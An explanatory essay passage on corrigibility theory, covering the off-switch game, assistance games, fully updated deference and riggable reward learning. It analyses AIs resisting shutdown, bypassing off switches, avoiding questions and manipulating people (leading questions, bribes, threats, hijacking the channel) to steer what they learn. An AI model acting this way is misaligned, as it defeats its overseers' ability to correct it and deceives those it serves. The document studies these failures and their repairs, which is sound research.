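The bottom row falls fastest because a confident assistant needs strong evidence to change its choice. With a 10% error rate, the answer "sea" lowers p from 0.9 to 0.5, and the assistant switches to the flexible ticket. With a 20% error rate, the same answer lowers p to only 0.69. The assistant then books the mountains whatever Ana replies, so it gains nothing by asking.

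No entry in the table is negative. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility, since the agent can always ignore it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions for this theorem: the agent's choice of action must not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, its plans must be consistent over time, and it must have a single well-behaved prior. The guarantee can fail if the agent has a set of priors, or if other people react to what it learns. The theorem also doesn't cover an AI that can influence the answer, which may avoid a question because of the reply it expects.

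The assistant calculates all these gains using its own prior. At p = 0.9, it does not ask if asking lowers the value of the outcome by 1.5. If Ana is a sea lover, she then gets a holiday worth 0, whereas one question would have given her a value of 8.5 after that reduction.

### The off-switch game

When an AI defers to a person, it asks her and also lets her decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used this idea to study whether an AI would let someone switch it off. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act immediately, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

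A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the robot can do no better than max(E[U], 0), by acting if the average is positive and switching itself off otherwise. The gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative. Let G be the expected benefit from the cases where U is positive, and L the expected harm from the cases where U is negative. Then E[U] = G − L, and the gain is G − max(G − L, 0), which is the smaller of G and L. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

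Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by leaving its off switch enabled.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the value of U. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. This falls to 2, the value of acting, at e = 0.4. If the robot were 90% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 8 and deferring 9 − 10e, so deferring would be better only for e below 0.1. In this example, a robot that would otherwise act gains by deferring only if the human's error rate is lower than the probability it assigns to the action being bad.

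A fixed error rate is a pessimistic assumption, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 0.1 chooses wrongly 27% of the time when U is plus or minus 10, so deferring is worth about 3.3. When U is plus or minus 30, she is wrong about 5% of the time, and deferring is worth 16.6, compared with 6 for acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the gain from deferring is

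σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ is the slope of π. The second term is what the robot would lose if something unrelated to U, such as lightning, overruled it equally often. The first term is how strongly her decision responds to U, multiplied by how uncertain the robot is. The robot defers if the first term is larger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what to do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would have little to do with whether the car was driving badly.

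*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the Boltzmann formula, which it describes as unrealistic in most cases. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the robot's beliefs and the pattern of human error.

A designer can strengthen an AI's incentive to defer by making it more uncertain about the human's preferences, but too much uncertainty makes the AI less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy observation of those preferences. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. A robot that has no information about the human's preferences will let her veto its proposal, but it has no basis for choosing which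 action to propose.

### Assistance games

The off-switch game belongs to a larger family. In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The same four researchers introduced these games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define one by the following parts:

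- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule giving the probability of the next state after both have acted
- a set of possible goals θ, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that scores the state and the two actions
- a prior over starting states and goals, and a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward. The robot's policy can depend on what the human has done, and the human's policy can depend on the robot's current beliefs. This is the main difference from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the human acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the human may choose a move with a lower immediate reward because it teaches the robot more.

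Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how much this can matter with a block-building task. The human and the robot are building one of two shapes, A or B, and two blocks are already in place. If the human wants A, her only good move is to add a block at the side. If she wants B, she can add one at the side or on top. Suppose she wants A and adds a block at the side. A robot that treats her as a perfectly rational person working alone gives this move a probability of 1 under A and 1/2 under B, since it assumes that she picks at random between equally good moves. If its prior for A was b, its posterior is

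2b / (1 + b)

The robot's posterior that she wants shape A is below 1/2 whenever b is below 1/3. For example, at b = 0.25 the posterior is 0.4, so the robot completes shape B. Adding a block on top would have made it more confident that she wanted B. The human therefore has no move that gets her shape A, even though the robot is trying to help her and includes A among the goals it considers.

To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac model the human as expecting the robot to learn from her moves. If she wanted B, she would prefer to add a block on top, because the robot could not mistake that move for a step towards A. Adding a block at the side therefore signals A. They prove that, for a class of games they call action-separable, one round of such reasoning produces an optimal pair of strategies and lets the human convey any goal, whatever the robot's prior.

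The drawback is a stronger assumption about her. If she wants B but gives no thought to the robot, she may add a block at the side and get shape A. Other researchers have objected to this sensitivity to the human model. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even if the model is inaccurate, the robot responds more to what she does, which gives her more control over the result. This helps someone who notices the robot's reactions and adapts to them, but it helps less if the person moves only once.

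Exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute because the robot has to plan over all the beliefs it might come to hold, so large-scale tests rely on approximations. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) avoids some of the difficulty by studying a simpler repeated game. In each round, the human sees a private state that represents her preferences and takes an action, and the assistant responds to that action alone. The paper gives efficient algorithms that let each player learn a near-optimal policy without central control.

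### When the human and the AI know different things

In the original off-switch game, the human knows U and everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. The human is still rational and still shares the AI's payoff.

In the main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

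| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0 the average of +3 for legacy code and −5 for modern code is negative, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average of −1 and +5 is positive, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and she allows it only on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The AI bypasses the off switch half the time, even though it has exactly the same goal as the human.

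Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss, and if the AI knows everything she knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a human who sees only the first digit does best with an AI that always defers, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the best AI runs one kind of code without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3. Her extra information lets the two divide the decisions more precisely, with the AI making some of them alone.

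Letting the AI send messages has a similar effect. If it can describe everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again, but adding one message to a limited vocabulary can make it defer less. More information or communication never lowers the payoff for players who coordinate perfectly. It can lower the payoff if the human ignores what the AI's request implies, and an AI could then have a reason to prefer that the human knew less.

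By assumption, every bypass raises the human's expected payoff, so these results do not show that such an AI is harmful. They do show that an observer cannot measure how well an AI's goals match a person's by how much it defers. The model also makes simplifying assumptions, including a single round and free human feedback. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original results depend on feedback being free.

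### When the AI's model is wrong

A robot that defers because of its calculations will stop deferring if the calculations contain a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which the mistake is a single wrong sign.

A person has one of two types, each with probability 0.5. A bold action is worth 2 to the first type and −50 to the second. A safe action is worth 1 to both. The person knows her type and tells the AI which action to take, and the AI treats her instruction as evidence. The AI has the right reward function with probability 0.9, and otherwise has one with a sign error that scores the bold action at 54 for the second type instead of −50. The AI does not consider that its reward function might be faulty.

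The faulty AI prefers the bold action for both types, so no instruction can change its choice. The person's orders are worth as little to it as Ana's answer was to the assistant at p = 0.9 with a 20% error rate. If everything else goes well, the person's expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05, so she would do better without the AI.

Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty AI treats the command as more evidence about the person's type and carries on. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does not apply, since it requires the AI's beliefs about U to be correct. If programmers hard-code the AI to obey the command, the person can always ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI starts on the bold one. She gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

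This works only if the AI cannot avoid the situation in which the person can tell it to shut down. If it can, the faulty AI will avoid it. Carey tries two repairs. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working AI shut down, so the person gets nothing. A reward equal to what the AI would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the command puts the AI at a small disadvantage, but fails if it brings a small benefit, such as spare parts from the dismantled shutdown button.

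Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little of the system as possible. He proposes a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that overrides the AI's actions even if the AI's prior, reward function or list of actions contains errors. The AI should have no incentive to remove the module and some incentive to keep it. He expects such a system could be described as an assistance game, but does not construct one.

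His sign error is extreme, and he chose it to make the argument clear. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a more ordinary mistake, a list of features that is too short or too long. In the paper's model, the reward of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights. In each round she orders an action. The robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far, then takes the action with the highest estimated reward, whether or not she ordered it.

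A robot with a correct model can gain by disobeying, because the human sometimes orders the wrong thing and a robot that has learned her weights can correct her. Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and that it obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational. The less rational she is, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own judgement, but the longer it takes to learn her weights, because her orders are less informative.

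Errors in a robot's model of what people care about change how often it obeys. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots whose models included extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, but still eventually outperformed blind obedience. Robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than if they had followed every order. For example, if Ana cares about the length of the journey and the assistant's model contains only the destination, her orders will look erratic. The assistant will mistake a preference it cannot represent for carelessness and overrule her.

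The robot's behavior also depends on how it estimates the weights. The optimal robot combines the human's orders with a prior, so a wrong assumption about her rationality can change its actions. A robot can instead ignore the prior and use the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that makes her past orders most probable. If this robot misjudges how rational she is, its estimated weights all scale by the same factor, so its choices stay the same. It also obeys her first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one.

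Milli and colleagues use this last property to test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and records how often its estimate from that order alone would have led it to obey. If that rate is not close to 100%, its list of features is probably too short, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

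Carey shows that the test can miss other errors, because it reveals only those that affect the AI's predictions. Suppose an AI treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always carries out the bad one. When the human keeps ordering the good action, the AI predicts every order correctly and passes the test, then does the bad action forever.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about U in their game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this the basis of an objection he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and includes an exchange about it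 between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of assistance games.

In the example where U is plus or minus 10, deferring gains 4 only because the robot does not know the sign of U. If it could learn the sign by watching the human for a week, without losing any utility, it would get the same 6 without giving her a veto. After that, it would gain nothing by deferring, and would lose something if she ever made a mistake. The robot therefore has an incentive to accept correction only while the human knows something it still expects to learn from her.

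Yudkowsky adds that the robot can stop learning before it is certain. It stops when it expects no further evidence worth gathering, and then maximises the average of the remaining candidate utility functions. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain. The post illustrates this with an AI whose candidate utility functions all involve paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI gains by asking people what the colour is, but has no further use for them once they answer.

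Russell replies that the example assumes an absurd prior, which gives zero probability to everything people actually want. With a broad prior, the AI would gradually converge on the true utility function, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. He argues that the off-switch argument also applies to continued observation, since that is itself an action. Unless the AI is certain that people would allow it to go on observing, it gains by letting them decide. He adds that even if the prior excludes the true function, people would probably still be much better off than through their own efforts, provided the prior includes a function whose maximisation gives them at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had.

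Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule people can currently state would settle on an average far from human values, and that maximising this average would be disastrous. If someone did find the right rule, people would never need to correct the resulting AI, but they still wouldn't be able to. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that people couldn't correct.

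The gain from deferring is the smaller of G and L, and it goes to zero as the AI's beliefs settle, whether or not they settle on the truth. Yudkowsky is therefore right that uncertainty alone does not make an AI permanently correctable, and Carey's example shows the same failure in an AI with a wrong reward function. But the calculations also support the other side, because if the prior includes the truth and the model of the human is correct, the AI stops deferring only when it no longer needs correction.

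Russell's 99.9% argument is weaker than it sounds because it defines closeness by the outcome, while a designer can see only whether two utility functions look alike. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an AI maximising an incomplete proxy can leave the person worse off, even if the proxy resembles the true utility function.

### Learning one's own values

In the models so far, the person knows what she wants and the AI is uncertain about it. London and Mohseni ask whether an agent also gains by thinking further about its own values before it acts.

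Suppose Ana is choosing for herself and values a mountain trip at 7, without having noticed that it could mean either a walking tour or a week in a spa hotel. If she thinks about it, she may find that she values one at 9 and the other at 5. Her original 7 was in effect the average of the two, so choosing the better one gains her 2.

London and Mohseni call this step refinement. The agent takes its best available act, A, and splits it into two more specific acts, with values u₁ and u₂ that it does not yet know. Their theorem states that refinement has strictly positive expected value under two main conditions. The first, a reflection principle, requires the agent's current value for A to equal the value it expects A to have after refinement:

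U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

Here q is the probability that A, if chosen without further specification, would turn out to be the first variant. The first condition excludes an agent that already expects to revise its valuation up or down. The second condition, refinement uncertainty, is that the agent gives positive probability to u₁ and u₂ being different. The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and it is strictly above it when they differ and both have positive weight. The expected value of choosing the better variant is therefore higher than U₀(A).

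The theorem assumes that thinking carries no penalty. If each refinement carries a penalty of c and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next gain is at least c. With gains of 2, 1 and 0.5 and a penalty of 0.8, Ana should refine twice, for a net gain of 1.4.

This result differs from Good's theorem because refinement adds new options, and the gain comes from being able to choose between them. The gain would disappear if Ana could book only "a mountain trip" and the travel agency picked the variant. When the assistant asks Ana about the sea, as in Good's theorem, the list of bookings stays the same. Her answer shows which one suits her, but it doesn't help if it cannot change the booking.

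Learning another person's values also requires a human model, because the assistant has to interpret what Ana says and does. London and Mohseni need no such model because their agent refines its own values. They rely instead on the reflection principle, which constrains only the agent's own expectations. An assistant that refined its estimate of Ana's tastes without consulting her could satisfy both conditions and expect to gain, even if its new distinctions had nothing to do with what she likes.

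## Can the AI steer what it learns about values?

The assistant's calculated gain from asking Ana was never negative, because it treated her taste as a fact that her answer could reveal but its question could not change. Some learning rules don't treat preferences this way. If an AI's values depend on what people tell it, and its actions affect what they say or whether it hears them, it can expect to do better by avoiding a question or by asking in a way that leads people to give the more convenient answer.

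### Cake or death

The simplest example comes from *Cake, or death!*, which is named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent assigns probability 0.5 to each of two utility functions. One awards a point for every cake the agent gives someone, and the other awards a point for every death it causes. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before it acts, it can ask its programmer which is better. Asking doesn't reduce the agent's utility, and the agent treats the answer as final.

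If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because they are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average and a cake is worth only 0.5. If it asks, it considers the answers "cake" and "death" equally likely, and it makes a cake after hearing "cake" and causes three deaths after hearing "death". The value of asking depends on which beliefs the agent uses to score these later actions.

In the naive version of the problem, the agent uses its present beliefs to value what it would do after asking. If it hears that cake is right, it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If it hears that death is right, it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1. Causing the three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

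The mistake corresponds to a small change in the general formula for value learning. The naive agent replaces p(C(u) | w), the probability that u is correct in world w, with p(C(u) | e, a), which depends only on its evidence so far and its action. It therefore uses the same probabilities in a world where the programmer has said "cake" as in one where she has said "death". Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, concludes more generally that an agent that judges its future actions by its current values will usually resist changes to those values. He considers the error obvious in the toy model but easy to make elsewhere without noticing.

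If the agent instead scores each action by the answer it will have received, the cake counts as 1 and the three deaths count as 3. Asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the agent asks.

### When the AI can foresee the answer

Now suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided between the two utility functions and cause three deaths, worth 1.5. It therefore avoids the question, even though it uses the correct formula and knows what the answer would be. Its probabilities change when it hears an answer but not when it predicts one.

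If the agent foresees the answer "death", asking is worth 3 points, so it would give up as much as 1.5 points for the chance to ask. If cakes were the easy option, it would be equally keen to hear "cake". Armstrong lists ways for a capable agent to get the reply it prefers. It could question people when they are tired, word its questions ambiguously, or choose examples that push people towards one principle. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answer.

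Ana's assistant can run into the same problem just by asking a leading question. Suppose the good hotels by the sea are full, so a sea trip is now worth only 7 to a sea lover. The other scores are as before, and p is 0.5. The assistant always treats Ana's answer as her taste. She answers a neutral question truthfully, but if the assistant asks, "Shall I book the lovely mountain lodge?", she always says yes.

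| What the assistant does | Value by its own rule | Average value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the neutral question | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Asks the leading question | 10 | 5 |
| Doesn't ask | 6 | 6 |

The assistant asks the leading question and books the mountains, which is worse for Ana on average than if it had never contacted her. An assistant with an accurate human model would predict that both kinds of Ana say yes to the lodge. Since her reply would leave p at 0.5, the leading question would be worth no more than asking nothing, and the assistant would ask the neutral one.

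### Conservation of expected evidence

An agent that uses Bayes' rule cannot steer its beliefs about facts in this way. Suppose it gives a hypothesis h the probability P(h) and is about to observe either o or not-o. The probability it expects to hold afterwards is

P(h | o) · P(o) + P(h | not-o) · P(not-o) = P(h)

The observation may move the probability up or down, but the agent cannot expect it to move in a particular direction. This is conservation of expected evidence. Armstrong proposes the same requirement for values, under the name "conservation of expected ethics". For every candidate u and every action a,

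E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

The agent can still learn under this condition. Asking about cake may move its probability that cake is valuable from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as it considers the two answers equally likely. If it already knows that the programmer will say "cake", it must value cake before asking. It then bakes one cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

The 2020 post *Learning and manipulating learning* shows why a designer might miss the difference between learning and manipulation. Someone tosses a coin and leaves it on a rock, and the side showing two hours later will fix the AI's reward function. The AI can visit the coin after one hour. The side showing when it leaves will still be showing an hour later, so its last observation predicts the result perfectly, even if it turned the coin over. The probabilities of the result given that observation are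 therefore the same whether the AI learns by looking at the coin or manipulates it. Conservation of expected evidence distinguishes the two cases. Looking at the coin removes the AI's uncertainty but leaves the expected probability of heads at 0.5, while setting the coin to heads raises it to 1.

The post also describes a rule that fails even though it resembles careful truth-seeking. One of two guards tells the truth and the other lies. The AI accepts the truth-teller's answer about what people want as soon as it is 99% sure which guard that is. It is 98% sure that the red guard is honest, it expects the red guard to say "cake", and deaths are easier to produce than cake. The AI therefore gains by not investigating further, or by forcing the red guard to say "death" before its confidence reaches 99%. By contrast, an AI that accepts the answer of the first guard it asks meets the formal standard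 for learning, even if that guard is the liar. It learns a fact about the world, though not the one people wanted it to learn.

### Moral and factual evidence combined

Conserving the expected probability of each candidate is still not enough. Armstrong changes the example so that either cakes or deaths are easy to make and the other is hard. The agent can make three of the easy one or one of the hard one, and it will learn which is easy before it acts. With its values split evenly, it will then choose the easy option, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

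Suppose a reliable source is about to tell the agent that the right option is the hard one. If the agent listens and then finds out which option is hard, it will make one unit of that option, worth 1. It therefore gains 0.5 by not listening. But the statement is symmetric between cake and death, so each keeps a probability of 0.5 whether or not the agent listens. The agent therefore satisfies the conservation rule even though it avoids the evidence.

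Listening does change the conditional probabilities. If cakes are easy, the statement lowers the probability that cake is right from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong therefore extends the rule to hold given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

If an agent obeys this rule and knows what the source would say, it must already favour the hard option. It will make one unit of that option whether or not it consults the source, so it has no reason to avoid the source.

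Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent, and he suspected that the rule might be too strong unless designers restrict the facts it covers. He also pointed out that designers may want a young AI to seek out its values, which the rule does not encourage. If they add a preference for learning, the agent again has a reason to avoid some evidence. For instance, it may avoid a person whose contrary opinion would make it less sure of what it has learned.

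### What counts as a world

A commenter on *Cake, or death!* argued that the foreseen answer causes trouble only because of how the post defines a world. The post has three worlds, each containing only what actually happens: the agent asks and hears "cake", it asks and hears "death", or it doesn't ask. The commenter was used to a different convention in decision theory, in which a world specifies what would happen under every strategy the agent might choose.

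With that definition, each world includes what the programmer would have said, even if the agent never asks her. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" knows it is in a world where she would say "cake". Cake is right in that world whatever the agent does, so the agent can no longer stay uncertain by not asking, which solves the problem.

The objection is sound for a single question with a single answer, but it is harder to apply when the answer depends on how the agent asks. In Ana's case, a world in the commenter's sense would include the fact that she answers "sea" to the neutral question and "mountains" to the leading one. The designer still has to decide which answer determines her taste in that world. A rule that uses whichever answer the assistant gets lets the assistant decide by choosing which question to ask.

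### One learning rule under three priors

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, by Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, makes this point precise. In its example, a child is choosing between two reward functions, one for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor. Banking is easier, so the banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives a reward of 1. The child can ask either its mother or its father, and the answer decides between the two functions.

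An environment in this model corresponds to the commenter's kind of world. It specifies what the mother would say and what the father would say, so there are four possible environments. The child always uses the same learning rule, but its prior over the environments determines what sort of rule it is.

| The child's prior | Asking the mother leads to | Asking the father leads to | The learning process is |
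|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on the career | Banker or doctor, even odds | Banker or doctor, even odds | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent even chance | Banker or doctor, even odds | Banker or doctor, even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father will say doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment. Formally, there must be some η that gives a probability to each reward function R in each environment μ, such that after any complete history h of actions and observations

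P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. When the parents agree, η assigns the banker function to the environment where both say "banker" and the doctor function to the one where both say "doctor". The child can find out which environment it is in by asking either parent.

A process is unriggable if the agent cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with, and riggable otherwise. Formally, let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the history onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy the agent could follow. This is conservation of expected evidence again, applied to whole reward functions.

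When the parents answer independently, asking either one gives even odds of the two careers, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because no suitable η exists. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of banking, so η must give banking a probability of 1 in every environment consistent with that answer, including this one. A child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain of medicine, so η must also give banking a probability of 0 in this environment, which is a contradiction.

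When the child knows that the parents disagree, it chooses its reward function instead of learning it. It does this by picking a parent, and it picks the mother because banking pays more.

A designer who wants an uninfluenceable process has to supply η. The AI cannot learn η by observing the environment because, as Armstrong argues in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, preferences are not simply facts about the universe. The AI needs bridging assumptions that link a person's behaviour to what she wants.

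### What unriggability does and does not prevent

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that a Bayesian agent conserves expected evidence. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable, and *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* uses a game of chess to show how much this can matter. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent's reward function gives 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward function so that it rewards a win by the other side. Rewarding a white win and rewarding a black win each still have a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But because losing is much easier than winning, the agent reverses its reward function and then loses on purpose.

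Armstrong's conditional rule for mixed evidence would exclude this process. Given that the coin will fall heads, the agent's choice still decides whether it wants white or black to win. Similarly, when the parents answer independently, the child's choice of parent still determines its career even given both answers.

The paper proves a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that makes the same predictions about observations, has the same average reward function after every complete history, and therefore leads to the same optimal behaviour. The new process may need a larger set of environments. It may also need reward functions that nobody put on the original list. In the example of the independent parents, one solution uses these:

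| Environment | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Both parents say "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| The parents disagree | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| Both parents say "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |

If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the first two rows is the banker function, as the original rule requires. But this interprets what the parents mean strangely, because two votes for banking make success as a doctor actively bad. The theorem therefore shows that the agent behaves as if it were learning about some fixed fact, which need not be the fact the designer cares about.

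### Accepting a loss on every candidate

Riggable processes can fail in a stranger way. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking the mother now loses the child 1 point under either reward function.

| Action | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Reward function the child ends up with | Score by that function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
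| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because it compares 9 with 1. It accepts a guaranteed loss under both functions so that it can adopt the one that is easier to satisfy.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* proves that an agent with an unriggable process, if it follows its best policy, never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate reward function. Given two such policies, we can choose a threshold for each candidate that lies below every score of the better policy and above every score of the worse one. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average reward function, and so to the same average threshold. The better policy's expected score is above this average and the worse policy's is below it, so the worse policy cannot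 be the agent's best.

A second theorem is that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent accept a guaranteed loss on all of them. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and preserves weighted averages. Subtracting 1 point whenever the child asks its mother is such a relabelling. Without this penalty, the child loses nothing by asking her, so a designer who tests the system only with the original rewards could easily conclude that it is safe.

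A reader of Armstrong's post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* asked whether the agent could choose its action using its current estimate of the reward function. Armstrong replied that this estimate depends on what the agent does. The naive version of "Cake or Death" shows another problem with the suggestion, because an agent that judges everything by its current estimate has a reason not to ask.

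### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg also tested these effects in a simulated world of twelve squares. The agent starts with a pile of money on the square above it and a stethoscope on the square below. Its father is one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 every turn. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall. The first parent it visits tells it which career is right, and until then it considers the two equally likely.

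The experiment compares this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, which aims for the career it would have learned by walking straight to its mother. The researchers treat the mother's answer as correct and score both agents by it. They trained the agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring, and ran each setup 1,000 times. The agents converged on the best policies, whose scores are given below.

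| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own rule | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
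| They agree, even odds | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, both agents can predict everything the parents will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money in one turn. The standard agent takes five turns because its rule makes it certain of banking only after it has heard its mother say so. Going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions, so the visit is another certain loss.

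When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent repeats the behaviour from "Cake or Death". As long as it asks nobody, it values the money at 5, half of 10. Asking would commit it to the stethoscope, which is worth at most 1. It therefore takes the money, even though it could predict either parent's answer. Its true score is −0.1.

If the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks its father because he is closer. Going to him and then to the right object takes three turns, compared with five for the mother. Half the time the parents agree, and the agent averages 5.2. The other half, it follows the wrong advice and gets −0.3, which brings its true average down to 2.45. By its own calculation, the agent gains 0.2 by travelling less, but it actually loses more than half of the reward it could have had.

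The world is small enough to calculate these scores by hand, so the experiment mainly confirms that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the bad policies without help. How bad they look also depends on the stipulation about the mother. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent would score 5.2 in the third row, and the counterfactual agent would be the one following the wrong parent half the time.

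### The counterfactual repair

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general method, which *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* explains with three instructions about an envelope. If the AI must maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence that function. If it must maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own and put it inside. The third instruction fixes this by referring to the reward function that people would have written an hour from now if they had never switched the AI on. The AI can still put a message in the envelope, but this gives it no information about what people would otherwise have written.

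To apply the method, the designer chooses a default policy π. In each environment μ, the new process gives a reward function R the probability that the original rule would have given it if the agent had followed π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h)

This quantity depends only on the environment and a fixed policy, so the new process is always uninfluenceable, however bad the original rule was. In Ana's case, the default could be a neutral question from the travel agency. Her reply to the assistant's leading question would then count only as evidence about what she would have told the agency.

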